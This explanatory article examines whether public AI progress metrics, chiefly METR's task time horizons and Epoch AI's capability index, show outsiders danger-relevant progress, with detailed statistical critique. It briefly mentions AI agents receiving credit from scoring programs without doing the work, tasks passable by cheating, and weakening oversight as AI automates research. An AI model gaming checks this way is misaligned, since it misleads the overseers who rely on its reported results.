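# Can public metrics show outsiders the AI progress that matters for danger?

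## What outsiders need to know, and what a metric must do to tell them

AI progress metrics are published numbers that track how capable artificial intelligence systems are and how quickly they improve. Some are scores on standard tests, some are estimates of how long a task a system can finish, and some are figures for how much of a company's own research AI now does. The best-known estimate of task length is the "time horizon" published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Developers produce many of these metrics, and nonprofits and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute produce others. Legislators, journalists and citizens depend on them because they cannot inspect the systems directly.

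Much of outsiders' interest in AI progress is about safety. Danger-relevant progress is any change in what AI systems can or will do, or in how people use them, that alters the chance of catastrophic harm. A legible metric is a published number that a non-specialist can read and compare over time. Such metrics can rise when the danger hasn't changed, or all stay flat while it grows.

### Progress without a product

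Most people meet AI through conversation, and they notice within days when a chatbot gets better at it, without needing a metric. But conversation is a poor guide to other abilities. In December 2024 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced o3, a model that scored about 72% on a test of real software repairs. The best score a year earlier had been 4.4%. *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible* (Lovely, 2025) recounts that major newspapers were running headlines about a slowdown at around the same time, and that users still saw chatbots miscount the letters in "strawberry".

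AI research automation, the use of AI systems to develop AI systems, is even less visible to the public. Its output is code, training data and experimental results, which mostly stay inside the company. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a closed workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, held in July 2025. One participant from a leading AI company described using internal tools to generate around a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built alone. Customers will never see these environments. Researchers at these companies also often start using a new model before its release, so outsiders may not know that the system doing the work exists.

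AI R&D matters for danger because it produces the next AI system. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible loop in which AI systems write improvements that yield more capable systems, which then write further improvements. Faster progress would bring destructive abilities sooner, including help with weapons of mass destruction, and give institutions less time to respond. Oversight could also weaken, because fewer people would do hands-on work and they would have far more machine-written code to check. Chan and colleagues also see ways oversight could improve, since AI agents leave detailed logs and researchers with less routine work could spend more time on oversight. Outsiders have very little data on whether oversight is getting stronger or weaker overall.

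Acceleration is not certain either. Some of the workshop's participants expected gains to compound. Others expected progress to be limited by the tasks AI cannot do, or by a shortage of computing power. Toner and colleagues doubted that new data would settle the matter in advance, because each side can explain away the other's evidence. One observer may see a failure as a permanent limit, while another sees it as a software fault that someone will soon fix. They still wanted the data, warning that an enormous acceleration could happen "in secret inside AI companies", with few visible effects until the resulting systems start operating in the outside world.

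### The vocabulary of testing

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides a benchmark into what its makers want to measure, the task that stands in for it, and the scoring rule. GSM8K, for instance, is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to solve grade-school word problems, and a model earns a point when its answer exactly matches the correct one.

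An agent is a model running in a loop. METR researcher David Rein describes the loop in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview recorded in September 2025. He says the model reads its instructions and the state of its environment, considers what to do, uses a tool, and repeats. Given a data file to process, an agent writes a short program, runs it, reads the error message and tries again, whereas a plain chatbot would stop after writing the program.

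Elicitation is the prompting, tools, budget and tuning that testers use to bring out a model's best performance, and it can change a score substantially. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models larger budgets of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. On FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on average. That average is based on six models and only 12 problems, with a margin of plus or minus 11 points, so the exact figure deserves little weight. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software test that evaluators already run with large budgets, nearly doubling the budget added 0.3 points. More importantly for tracking progress, the two oldest models levelled off early on FrontierMath, while later ones generally kept improving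 as the budget grew. A test with a small fixed budget may therefore understate progress by more each year.

A test is saturated when top models score so high that it no longer separates them. MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, is an example. Several leading models have passed 90 on it, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), and the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 no longer report a score.

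In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) built an index to measure how common this is. The index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores divided by the statistical uncertainty in that gap. It approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to the uncertainty. To stop very large tests from dominating, they calculate the uncertainty as if a test had only the square root of its actual number of questions. Suppose the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 90% on a test of 10,000 questions. The test is treated as having 100 questions, so the uncertainty is about 4 points, R is about 0.5 and the index is 0.78, which they class as high saturation.

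By this measure, 29 of 60 benchmarks showed high or very high saturation, but that result depends heavily on the square-root step. With all 10,000 questions counted, the same two-point gap would give an index close to zero. When Akhtar and colleagues dropped the step as a check, the ranking of the benchmarks stayed much the same (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of them kept their category. The ranking is therefore more robust than the finding that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated. A good test may become saturated simply because models have mastered the task, but it then can't measure anything they learn afterwards.

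Validity is the degree to which a score measures what people take it to measure. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how well it handles large numbers, which language models struggle with. In their review of 445 benchmarks from leading research conferences, they found that 53% included evidence of validity and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

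### Four questions for any number

Four questions apply to every metric of AI progress:

1. Does the number measure the ability it names?
2. Does that ability bear on danger?
3. Does the number reach outsiders in time?
4. Do readers draw the right conclusion?

Validity, elicitation and saturation all affect how well a metric measures an ability. The metric is relevant to danger only if there is a way for that ability to lead to harm, and even an excellent test can lack this link.

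In an invented example, a nonprofit builds a test from 500 real software bugs. Experienced engineers confirm that the accepted repairs work and that the bugs resemble those they meet in their jobs. Over a year the best score rises from 60% to 95%, and newspapers report that AI is about to automate AI research. But researchers at the leading company spend only four hours of a 40-hour week on bugs. They spend the rest deciding which experiments to run and interpreting the results, and AI hasn't changed that work. If AI saves a share of their bug-fixing time equal to its score, the same week's research took 37.6 hours at the start of the year and takes 36.2 at the end, a speed-up of about 4%. The metric therefore passes the first question but fails the second as a measure of research automation.

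The same score might be more informative about another danger, such as hacking, because a system that repairs bugs well may also be good at finding bugs to exploit. Answering the second question therefore requires naming the harm.

The invented case is close to the real one. Most benchmarks relevant to AI research test software engineering, as Chan and colleagues point out, and few cover generating and ranking research ideas. In January 2026 Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmark for coming up with ideas or setting a research strategy.

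How soon outsiders can see progress depends on the kind of evidence. Toner and colleagues expect benchmarks to show progress early and figures on actual use inside companies to show it later, since an ability exists before people adopt it. Either kind of evidence can arrive later still for unreleased models, because disclosure is mostly voluntary and patchy. For the hardest research tasks, they warn that outsiders may see little sign of progress until shortly before full automation.

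Readers can misinterpret an accurate figure, and even a missing one. The comparison of Indian models leaves blanks for GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 on MMLU, one of the tests where the Indian models do best. A hurried reader could take the blanks for weakness. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* attributes many such gaps to developers deliberately moving on to harder tests, but allows that a developer may also drop a test because of cost or positioning.

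### Goodhart's law

Once people care about a number, some will try to influence it. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people put pressure on it "for control purposes" (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). The popular version is that a measure used as a target tends to stop being a good measure.

The name covers two different problems. One is a proxy that was imperfect from the start. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Height correlates only loosely with skill, so the tallest candidate is probably not the best player, even though nobody has cheated. A selector who knows how loose the correlation is can discount for it.

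The other problem starts when people act to raise the number. If the team pays for height, candidates will wear thick-soled shoes, and measured height will predict skill less well than it used to. Discounting measured height by its old correlation with skill will then no longer work.

AI metrics are both loose measures and open to distortion by incentives. A coding benchmark is a loose guide to research ability even if no developer trains for it. When a high score helps to sell a model, developers have a reason to train on similar tasks, and a ten-point rise may then reflect less general improvement than it did before. A company also has a reason to score low on a danger test if a high score would require it to pay for stronger safeguards. Keeping the test questions secret may help. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, but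 only four of their 60 benchmarks were private, too few to show that secrecy is useless.

Manheim and Garrabrant divided the law further into four mechanisms, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises. The basketball draft is an example of the "regressional" kind. In the "extremal" kind, the link between proxy and goal changes at extreme values. In the "causal" kind, the proxy doesn't cause the goal, so raising the proxy may not advance the goal. The thick-soled shoes are an example of the "adversarial" kind.

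How much harm this does depends on how far the proxy can diverge from the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it does damage. They proved that which form applies depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal, meaning how often very large discrepancies occur. Where these are common enough, the highest scores come mainly from the discrepancy and are weak evidence about the goal.

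### Problems that leaders can see

Even a valid and honest metric affects what its readers do, and here an argument about safety research applies. Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems*, sorted safety problems by whether people in charge can grasp them. A legible problem is one that company leaders and policymakers find obvious or can understand. Dai thinks they are unlikely to deploy an AI system, or to allow others to, while such a problem plainly remains open. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so they may well go ahead with it unsolved. (Dai grants that this is really a spectrum.)

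Dai concludes, uncomfortably for much of the field, that solving a legible problem removes a reason to delay deployment and so leaves less time to work on the illegible ones. Making an illegible problem legible doesn't have this drawback, and Dai ranks it above working directly on problems of either kind. Dai's follow-up, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025), lists some candidates, including the likelihood that attackers will have the advantage over defenders and the need for AI systems to be competent at philosophy before people rely on them for safety research.

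Dai's argument about problems also applies to metrics. A published test makes one danger legible, and a reassuring result then removes a reason to wait, even when nobody has measured the danger that matters. A company could pass every well-known test for help with weapons, then use a system internally when no figure shows how it affects the pace of the company's own research. If Dai is right, a rough number for an unmeasured danger is more useful than extra precision about a danger that everyone already watches.

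One reader of Dai's post objected that all this rests on a "halt assumption", that powerful decision-makers will want to stop when they can see that problems remain unsolved, and doubted that they would. About a week after Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler", the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI. A single contract is thin evidence, and an offensive chatbot is far from a catastrophic hazard. Still, if the reader is right, even a perfectly clear metric won't stop anyone unless a law, a contract or a company's own policy ties a decision to it. The objection also somewhat weakens Dai's worry about solving legible problems, since leaders who would deploy regardless are not waiting for those problems to be solved.

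## Task time horizons: how they are calculated and how firm they are

METR's time horizon expresses an AI system's ability in human working time, which means more than a score of 72% to someone who has never seen the test. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. GPT-4 (2023) has a horizon of about 4 minutes, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) has one of about 12 hours.

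Those hours measure how hard the tasks are. When a model succeeds at one, it typically finishes several times faster than a person would.

### From tasks to a curve

METR starts with a collection of tasks. For most of 2026 it used a set of 228, which take people anywhere from a second to more than 20 hours. A short task may require a single fact, and a longer one a working program or a trained classifier (software that sorts items into categories). Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's web page for its estimates, describes the tasks as self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a program can check.

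METR then times professionals doing the tasks. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, get roughly the same instructions and tools as the AI, and are asked to work as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours (the square root of 1 × 4). This gives a single slow worker less influence than an ordinary average would.

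Next, METR runs the model as an agent. Staff choose the prompting and tools using a small separate set of tasks, then launch six to eight attempts at each task in the main set, with a limit on time and tokens. Software and human reviewers look for attempts that received credit from the scoring program without doing the work, and the reviewers correct those scores. The process takes at least one to two weeks.

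The last step turns all these passes and failures into one number. METR assumes that a model's chance of success falls along an S-shaped logistic curve as tasks get longer, with each doubling of length counting as an equal step:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b × log₂(h / t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% horizon and b is the slope, which sets how much the odds of success fall each time t doubles. The left-hand side is the logarithm of those odds. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero, so p is 50%. Solving for p gives p = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × log₂(h / t))).

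For each model separately, METR finds the h and b that make the observed results most likely. It groups similar tasks into about 80 families and weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks has the same total weight as four unrelated tasks. METR reads the 80% horizon off the same curve.

For example, METR's March 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6 give a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, a gap of 3.36 doublings. At 80% success the odds are 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386, so b, the drop in log-odds per doubling, is 1.386 / 3.36, or about 0.41. Each doubling of task length therefore cuts the odds of success by about a third. A 40-hour task is 1.74 doublings longer than the 50% horizon, so its log-odds are −0.41 × 1.74, or −0.71, and the predicted success rate is 33%. For a 15-minute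 task, the predicted rate is 91%.

The curve's slope is shallow. It implies that Opus 4.6 fails one in five tasks that take a person just over an hour, but finishes a third of those that take a full working week. The second figure is an extrapolation, because no task in the collection takes longer than 30 hours.

In practice, a 50% success rate means something between even odds on every task and certain success on half of them. METR looked at the results of GPT-5, whose horizon it then put at 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

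### Where the human times come from

Time horizon estimates depend on how long tasks take humans, and METR has good timings for only some of its tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that about four people typically attempted each task. METR had no valid timing for 29% of the tasks, for example because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead. Timings are scarcest at the task lengths the leading models have now reached. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* reports that METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January 2026 collection.

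Both the measured timings and the expert estimates of task length are noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within about a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of 4. A task that an expert estimates will take 16 hours might actually take 4 hours or 64.

When estimates of task length contain errors, the longest estimates tend to be too high. METR therefore thinks most of its longest tasks are probably shorter than listed, which would inflate the 50% horizons of the strongest models.

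The human time assigned to a task also depends on who does it. METR's contractors start each task without context, whereas an engineer at work already knows the code, the colleagues and the history of the project. METR suggests reading a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, and thinks its times probably overstate how long an expert familiar with the work would need.

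### A test that kept running out

The March 2025 paper found that the longest time horizon among available models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The trend was smooth, but most of the tasks used to measure it took human contractors eight hours or less (METR's *February 2026 progress report*).

By the end of 2025 the best models had horizons of several hours, and the shortage of tasks at that length had become a common complaint. *How to game the METR plot* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that few tasks fell in the range that decided comparisons between that year's models, which also makes it easier for developers to train towards those tasks. In the comments, one reader argued that there was too little data for reliable conclusions, citing Claude Opus 4.5, whose estimated horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes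 to 20 hours 25 minutes. Another replied that many different curves fit the results and still give an exponential trend. Both can be right, because the trend across many models can be clear even when each model's horizon is uncertain.

METR responded mainly by adding tasks. In January 2026 it enlarged the collection from 170 tasks to 228, adding 73, removing 15 and revising 53. Many of the removed and revised tasks had confusing descriptions or faulty scoring, or could be passed by cheating. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times, but METR still called the intervals "very wide".

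The change of tasks also shifted the estimates for unchanged models. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Because older models scored lower and newer ones higher, the trend line became steeper, and the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. METR had switched its testing software at the same time, but when it ran three models on the new tasks with both the old and new software, the horizons were nearly identical. It concluded that the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty, and accepted the shift in exchange for a better test.

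The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because METR reused its old estimates for the three oldest models, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, instead of rerunning them.

A mistake in METR's analysis made every curve too shallow. Its fitting program penalized steep slopes, a common precaution called regularization, but the penalty was too strong. For the strongest models, a shallower curve crosses the 50% line at a longer task length. Removing the penalty on 3 March 2026 lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The estimate for Opus 4.6, added in February at about 14.5 hours, fell to 12 hours.

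Even the corrected figure was imprecise, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the tests were close to saturation. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours (a narrower count than METR's 31) at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. When a model fails so few tasks, it is hard to estimate the task length at which its success rate falls to one half. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, it also posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

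After that, the series stopped until the autumn. METR's public estimates also have gaps because it publishes figures only for released models and lacks the staff to test all of them. In August, its list of recent models without a time horizon estimate included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's evidence on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and warned in the rest of the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, a news story that draws on The Information, that METR had added much longer tasks and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. According to the same report, the frontier horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months, although models still fell short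 of people on work that needs judgment.

The series has been hard to forecast. In January, Cotra's median guess for the best horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By early March, Cotra had raised it to over 100 hours. The November figure is about 40 hours, assuming a five-day working week, which is at the top of the January range and well below the March guess.

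### One model under several analyses

In the same month that it corrected the regularization mistake, METR published a check of its other modelling choices. Opus 4.6 was the hardest case, being closest to the end of the task collection, where the data constrain the curve least. These are METR's estimates for it under different assumptions:

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
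|---|---|---|
| First published, with the regularization mistake | about 14 h 30 min | about 1 h 3 min |
| Corrected | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min |
| Corrected, with only successes on tasks under 15 minutes | about 9 h | over 2 h |
| Corrected, private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | about 51 min |
| Corrected, adjusted for noise in task lengths | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min |

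In the strangest of these results, METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 never failed a task under 15 minutes, and its 50% horizon fell by a quarter, even though the altered record is strictly better than the real one. This happens because the curve has a rigid shape. A logistic curve with a steep slope predicts almost perfect success on very easy tasks, so a few failures there make the fitted slope shallower, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks. Removing those failures steepens the slope, which shortens the 50% horizon and nearly doubles the 80% horizon.

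METR tried about ten other ways of fitting success against task length, including a simple rolling average and curves that allow for occasional failures on trivial tasks. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. One of the simplest changes, giving all models the same slope, predicted unseen results best, apparently because separate slopes added more noise than information.

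A model's 80% horizon can also go down when the model improves on tasks so hard that it usually fails them. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) explained that this happens because the logistic curve has only two adjustable numbers, so its top and bottom can't be fitted separately. METR described the 80% figure as something of an afterthought and said a more flexible curve would be better. It kept the logistic curve partly because people find it easy to understand.

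A handful of tasks can greatly change a model's estimated horizon. METR has published the instructions and solutions for about 15% of its tasks and asked developers not to train on them. Using only the remaining, private tasks changes the 50% horizon by only 5 to 10% in either direction for most models, but lowers it by 40% for Opus 4.6. Nearly all of that drop comes from leaving out RE-Bench, a group of five machine learning research tasks. Opus 4.5 succeeded between 0% and 50% of the time on four of these tasks, while Opus 4.6 succeeded between 86% and 100% of the time.

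METR's simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised the public tasks, and Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of them. The model also does well on other optimisation tasks. METR's explanation is that a small number of tasks can have a large effect on one model's horizon. This seems likely, and it is also a reason not to rely heavily on that horizon.

To adjust for noise in the task lengths, METR added extra random error to them, measured how much the horizon changed, and extrapolated backwards to estimate the horizon with no error. This lowers the 12-hour estimate to about 7.5 hours. The extrapolation is rough, because adding about as much noise as the data already contain could leave the horizon unchanged or raise it by 150%. A cruder check, which capped task lengths at eight hours, lowered recent horizons by only 10 to 15%.

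Most of METR's checks suggest that its 50% figures for recent models are too high, but another analysis suggests they are too low. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a LessWrong post from 29 November, ErnestScribbler (2026) examined the failed human attempts, which METR leaves out when it calculates a task's length. A person who gives up after six hours shows that the task can take longer than that, so counting only successful attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are. Accounting for the failures raised models' horizons by 28 to 47%.

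METR calculates its intervals by repeatedly drawing task families, tasks and attempts at random and refitting the curve each time. The intervals therefore reflect how much the horizon depends on which tasks are in the collection, but they treat the human time for each task as exact. ErnestScribbler also included the uncertainty in human times, which widened the intervals by 14%.

A systematic error would be more serious. If METR's contractors as a group were slower or faster than the intended "skilled human" by as much as individuals differ from one another, every horizon would move up or down by a factor of about 2.3. METR's own estimate of the spread between individuals is close to this, with a standard deviation equivalent to a factor of about 2.2. So a 12-hour horizon could become 5 or 28 hours with a different, equally defensible choice of people.

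Doubling times changed far less, by under 10% in every version of the analysis. This is because if every task really takes 2.3 times longer than METR thinks, every model's horizon is also 2.3 times longer, and the time between doublings stays the same. The trend would change only if the error differed between short and long tasks. ErnestScribbler describes a possible cause of such a difference, which the public data cannot rule out. METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people. The listed times for long tasks would then be too short relative to those for short tasks, and true growth would be faster than the chart shows.

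### Whether each doubling is worth the same

On METR's chart, a rise from 3 minutes to 30 is the same size as a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested whether these are equal steps for an AI.

Nguyen and Fithian took METR's results for 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks and estimated each task's difficulty from which systems had passed it. They used item-response theory, a family of methods that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. METR assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a task takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the line with a spline, a flexible, smooth curve, and fitted the same spline for all 26 systems.

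The spline was close to straight over most of the range, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. For an AI, a half-hour task in this collection is barely harder than a two-minute one. Once a system can do the two-minute tasks, a small gain in ability lets it do the half-hour ones too, so its horizon will rise sharply. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger gain.

They tested the new curves by fitting them to four-fifths of the task families and predicting results on the remaining fifth, repeating this until every family had served as the test. On all 12 measures of predictive accuracy, both versions of their model scored better than the straight-line version that had done best in METR's own tests. Much of the gain came from GPT-4-era systems, which had horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The new horizon estimates for some of these systems fall outside METR's original 95% intervals.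 For most individual systems, the margin of error was too wide to show a difference. The old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest systems, so the finding changes little for Opus 4.6.

It also doesn't undermine the overall trend, which Nguyen and Fithian say they do not dispute. They also calculated each system's ability directly, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own improved time horizons did. METR's chart may therefore track general ability on its tasks better than it tracks the human time, in minutes, shown on its axis.

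The pattern could change again as tasks get longer. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the straight line continues past the present limit of about 30 hours, and Cotra argues that it might flatten because longer projects are easier to divide. Several people can't usefully share the debugging of one failing test, because each step depends on the last. They can more easily share a month-long project, and one that takes years of labour is nearly always a collection of smaller jobs. If AI agents can split up a long project, pass the parts among themselves and keep good records, a system that reliably does 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of any size.

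Cotra doubts that this will fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task. But to the extent that it does, the horizon could jump from weeks to years with little change in underlying ability. METR excludes the clearest cases by counting a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Real software projects are harder to classify, and one of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need.

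Outside software, human time is sometimes a poor guide to what AI finds hard. Nguyen and Fithian point to METR's own work on video understanding, where human time had little correlation with AI difficulty, and to a 2026 analysis by Mertens and colleagues that found only a weak connection across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming puzzles. The method ranked models sensibly, and a different curve, in which success decays exponentially with human time, gave very similar rankings and horizons of the same order of magnitude. The paper cautions that such horizons depend on the choice of human baseline, the kind of task and the mix of attempts. METR reports similar exponential trends in several other fields, at very different levels, and expects horizons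 across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, so a "12-hour horizon" needs the qualifier "on METR's software tasks".

### How much weight the trend and the levels can take

The exponential growth is the firm part of these estimates. On self-contained technical tasks with automatic scoring, the best models' horizons have doubled about every seven months or faster since 2019. That result holds with a new set of tasks, with several kinds of curve and despite large errors in the human times. Errors in the level of the horizons have a limited effect on forecasts. If the level is off by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, the date at which models reach a given horizon shifts by about eight months at the old pace and by little more than four at the pace of November 2026.

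The size of the speedup is less certain. Dividing the old doubling time of 196 days by the new one of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, gives an acceleration of roughly 1.8 times. But the two figures come from different sets of tasks, and the January revision had already shown that new tasks alone can cut a doubling time by a fifth. However, the pace has quickened since 2024 on both of METR's earlier task sets, with doubling times of 109 days on one and 89 on the other.

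The future shape of the growth is even less certain. METR defends a steady exponential because, for models released up to March 2025, it fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (a curve whose doublings come ever faster). It also sees no slowdown that would justify a curve that levels off. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four plausible growth curves to the larger January data. They fitted past growth about equally well but gave very different forecasts. An exponential is therefore a reasonable summary of growth so far, but the data can't establish whether it will continue. Moss also judged METR's 80% horizons to be wrong by an order of magnitude, far more than the factor of two in METR's own checks, which is another reason to treat those figures with caution.

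The estimated time horizon of any one model is weak evidence. METR's lowest estimate for Opus 4.6 combines private tasks, the noise adjustment and a curve that allows for occasional failures on trivial tasks. It is 5 hours 9 minutes. The 95% interval runs from just above that to 66 hours. METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any of its statistical choices.

Small gaps in horizon between models deserve the least weight, because a shallow curve turns a slight difference in success rate into a much larger difference in horizon. With the slope of Opus 4.6, a model that succeeds on 55% of 12-hour tasks instead of 50% has a horizon of nearly 17 hours instead of 12. The January figures were 3 hours 34 minutes for GPT-5 and 5 hours 20 minutes for Opus 4.5, which is about 50% longer. If both models had the slope of Opus 4.6, that gap would correspond to about six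 percentage points of success on the same tasks. Their intervals overlap widely, from about 2 to 8 hours for GPT-5 and from about 3 to 12 for Opus 4.5. The overlap somewhat exaggerates the doubt about which model is better, since both took the same tests and an unusually easy batch of tasks would have helped them both, but how much better remains quite uncertain.

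## Capability indices, dashboards and text-prediction scores

METR's time horizon comes from a single collection of tasks, so it becomes less precise once models can complete most of them. A capability index is meant to avoid this problem by combining many tests into one score per model. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI publishes the results on its website, one of several public dashboards for comparing models.

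### Comparing models that took different tests

A plain average of benchmark scores wouldn't work, because few models have been tested on every benchmark and the benchmarks differ in difficulty. A model from 2023 may have results only on benchmarks that are now saturated, and a model from 2026 only on much harder ones.

Epoch AI deals with this using item-response theory, a family of methods that Nguyen and Fithian also applied to METR's tasks. Educational testers developed it to compare students who had taken different exams. Epoch AI gives each model a capability score and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. The slope is how quickly the benchmark saturates as models improve. Epoch AI likens the models to chess players with Elo ratings and the benchmarks to chess puzzles that have their own ratings.

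In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, a logistic curve links the three numbers:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the benchmark's slope. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. A program fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes to the known scores at once, so nobody has to decide by hand which tests are hard.

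Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1. An older model took only the easy one and scored 73%. A newer model took only the hard one and scored 62%. The older model has the higher raw score, but on an easier test. A third model took both tests and scored 88% on the easy one and 50% on the hard one. On this curve, those scores put the third model 20 points above the easy benchmark's difficulty and level with the hard one's, so the hard benchmark is 20 points more difficult.

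If the easy benchmark is at 130, the hard one is at 150. The older model's 73% puts it 10 points above the easy benchmark, at 140. The newer model's 62% puts it 5 points above the hard benchmark, at 155. The curve predicts that the older model would score 27% on the hard benchmark.

The real calculation also has to estimate the slopes, which takes many models with overlapping results, and the comparison depends on the accuracy of those results. If the third model had trained on the easy benchmark's questions, its 88% would be too high. The hard benchmark would then look harder than it is, and the newer model's capability score would rise even though its own result was accurate.

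### What a point is worth

Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) scores 150, and there is no maximum. Only the differences between scores are meaningful, so a model at 165 is not 10% more capable than one at 150, just as 22°C is not 10% hotter than 20°C.

Even a given difference in score doesn't translate into a fixed gain on any test. In the invented example, a model that goes from 150 to 160 improves from 50% to 73% on the hard benchmark, but only from 88% to 95% on the easy one. Ten points at the top of the scale also don't necessarily add as much usefulness or danger as ten points lower down, because the spacing between models comes from the assumed curve and the available tests.

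Small gaps between models' scores mean little when their uncertainty intervals overlap. In Epoch AI's table of record-setting models, GPT-5.2 Pro scores 155.1 (interval 153.0 to 157.2) and GPT-5.3 Codex scores 156.2 (153.7 to 159.7). Epoch also re-estimates all scores as new results arrive, so a published score can change. Google's Gemini 3 Pro has 153.1 in the table of record-setting models and 154.0 in another Epoch table. Comparisons are therefore more reliable between scores from the same edition of the index.

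### Has progress sped up?

In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), Epoch AI tested how well eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola, predicted four metrics: ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning code under tight restrictions. Epoch fitted each kind of curve to the early part of each metric's record and checked how well it predicted the next six months, then added one more data point and repeated the test.

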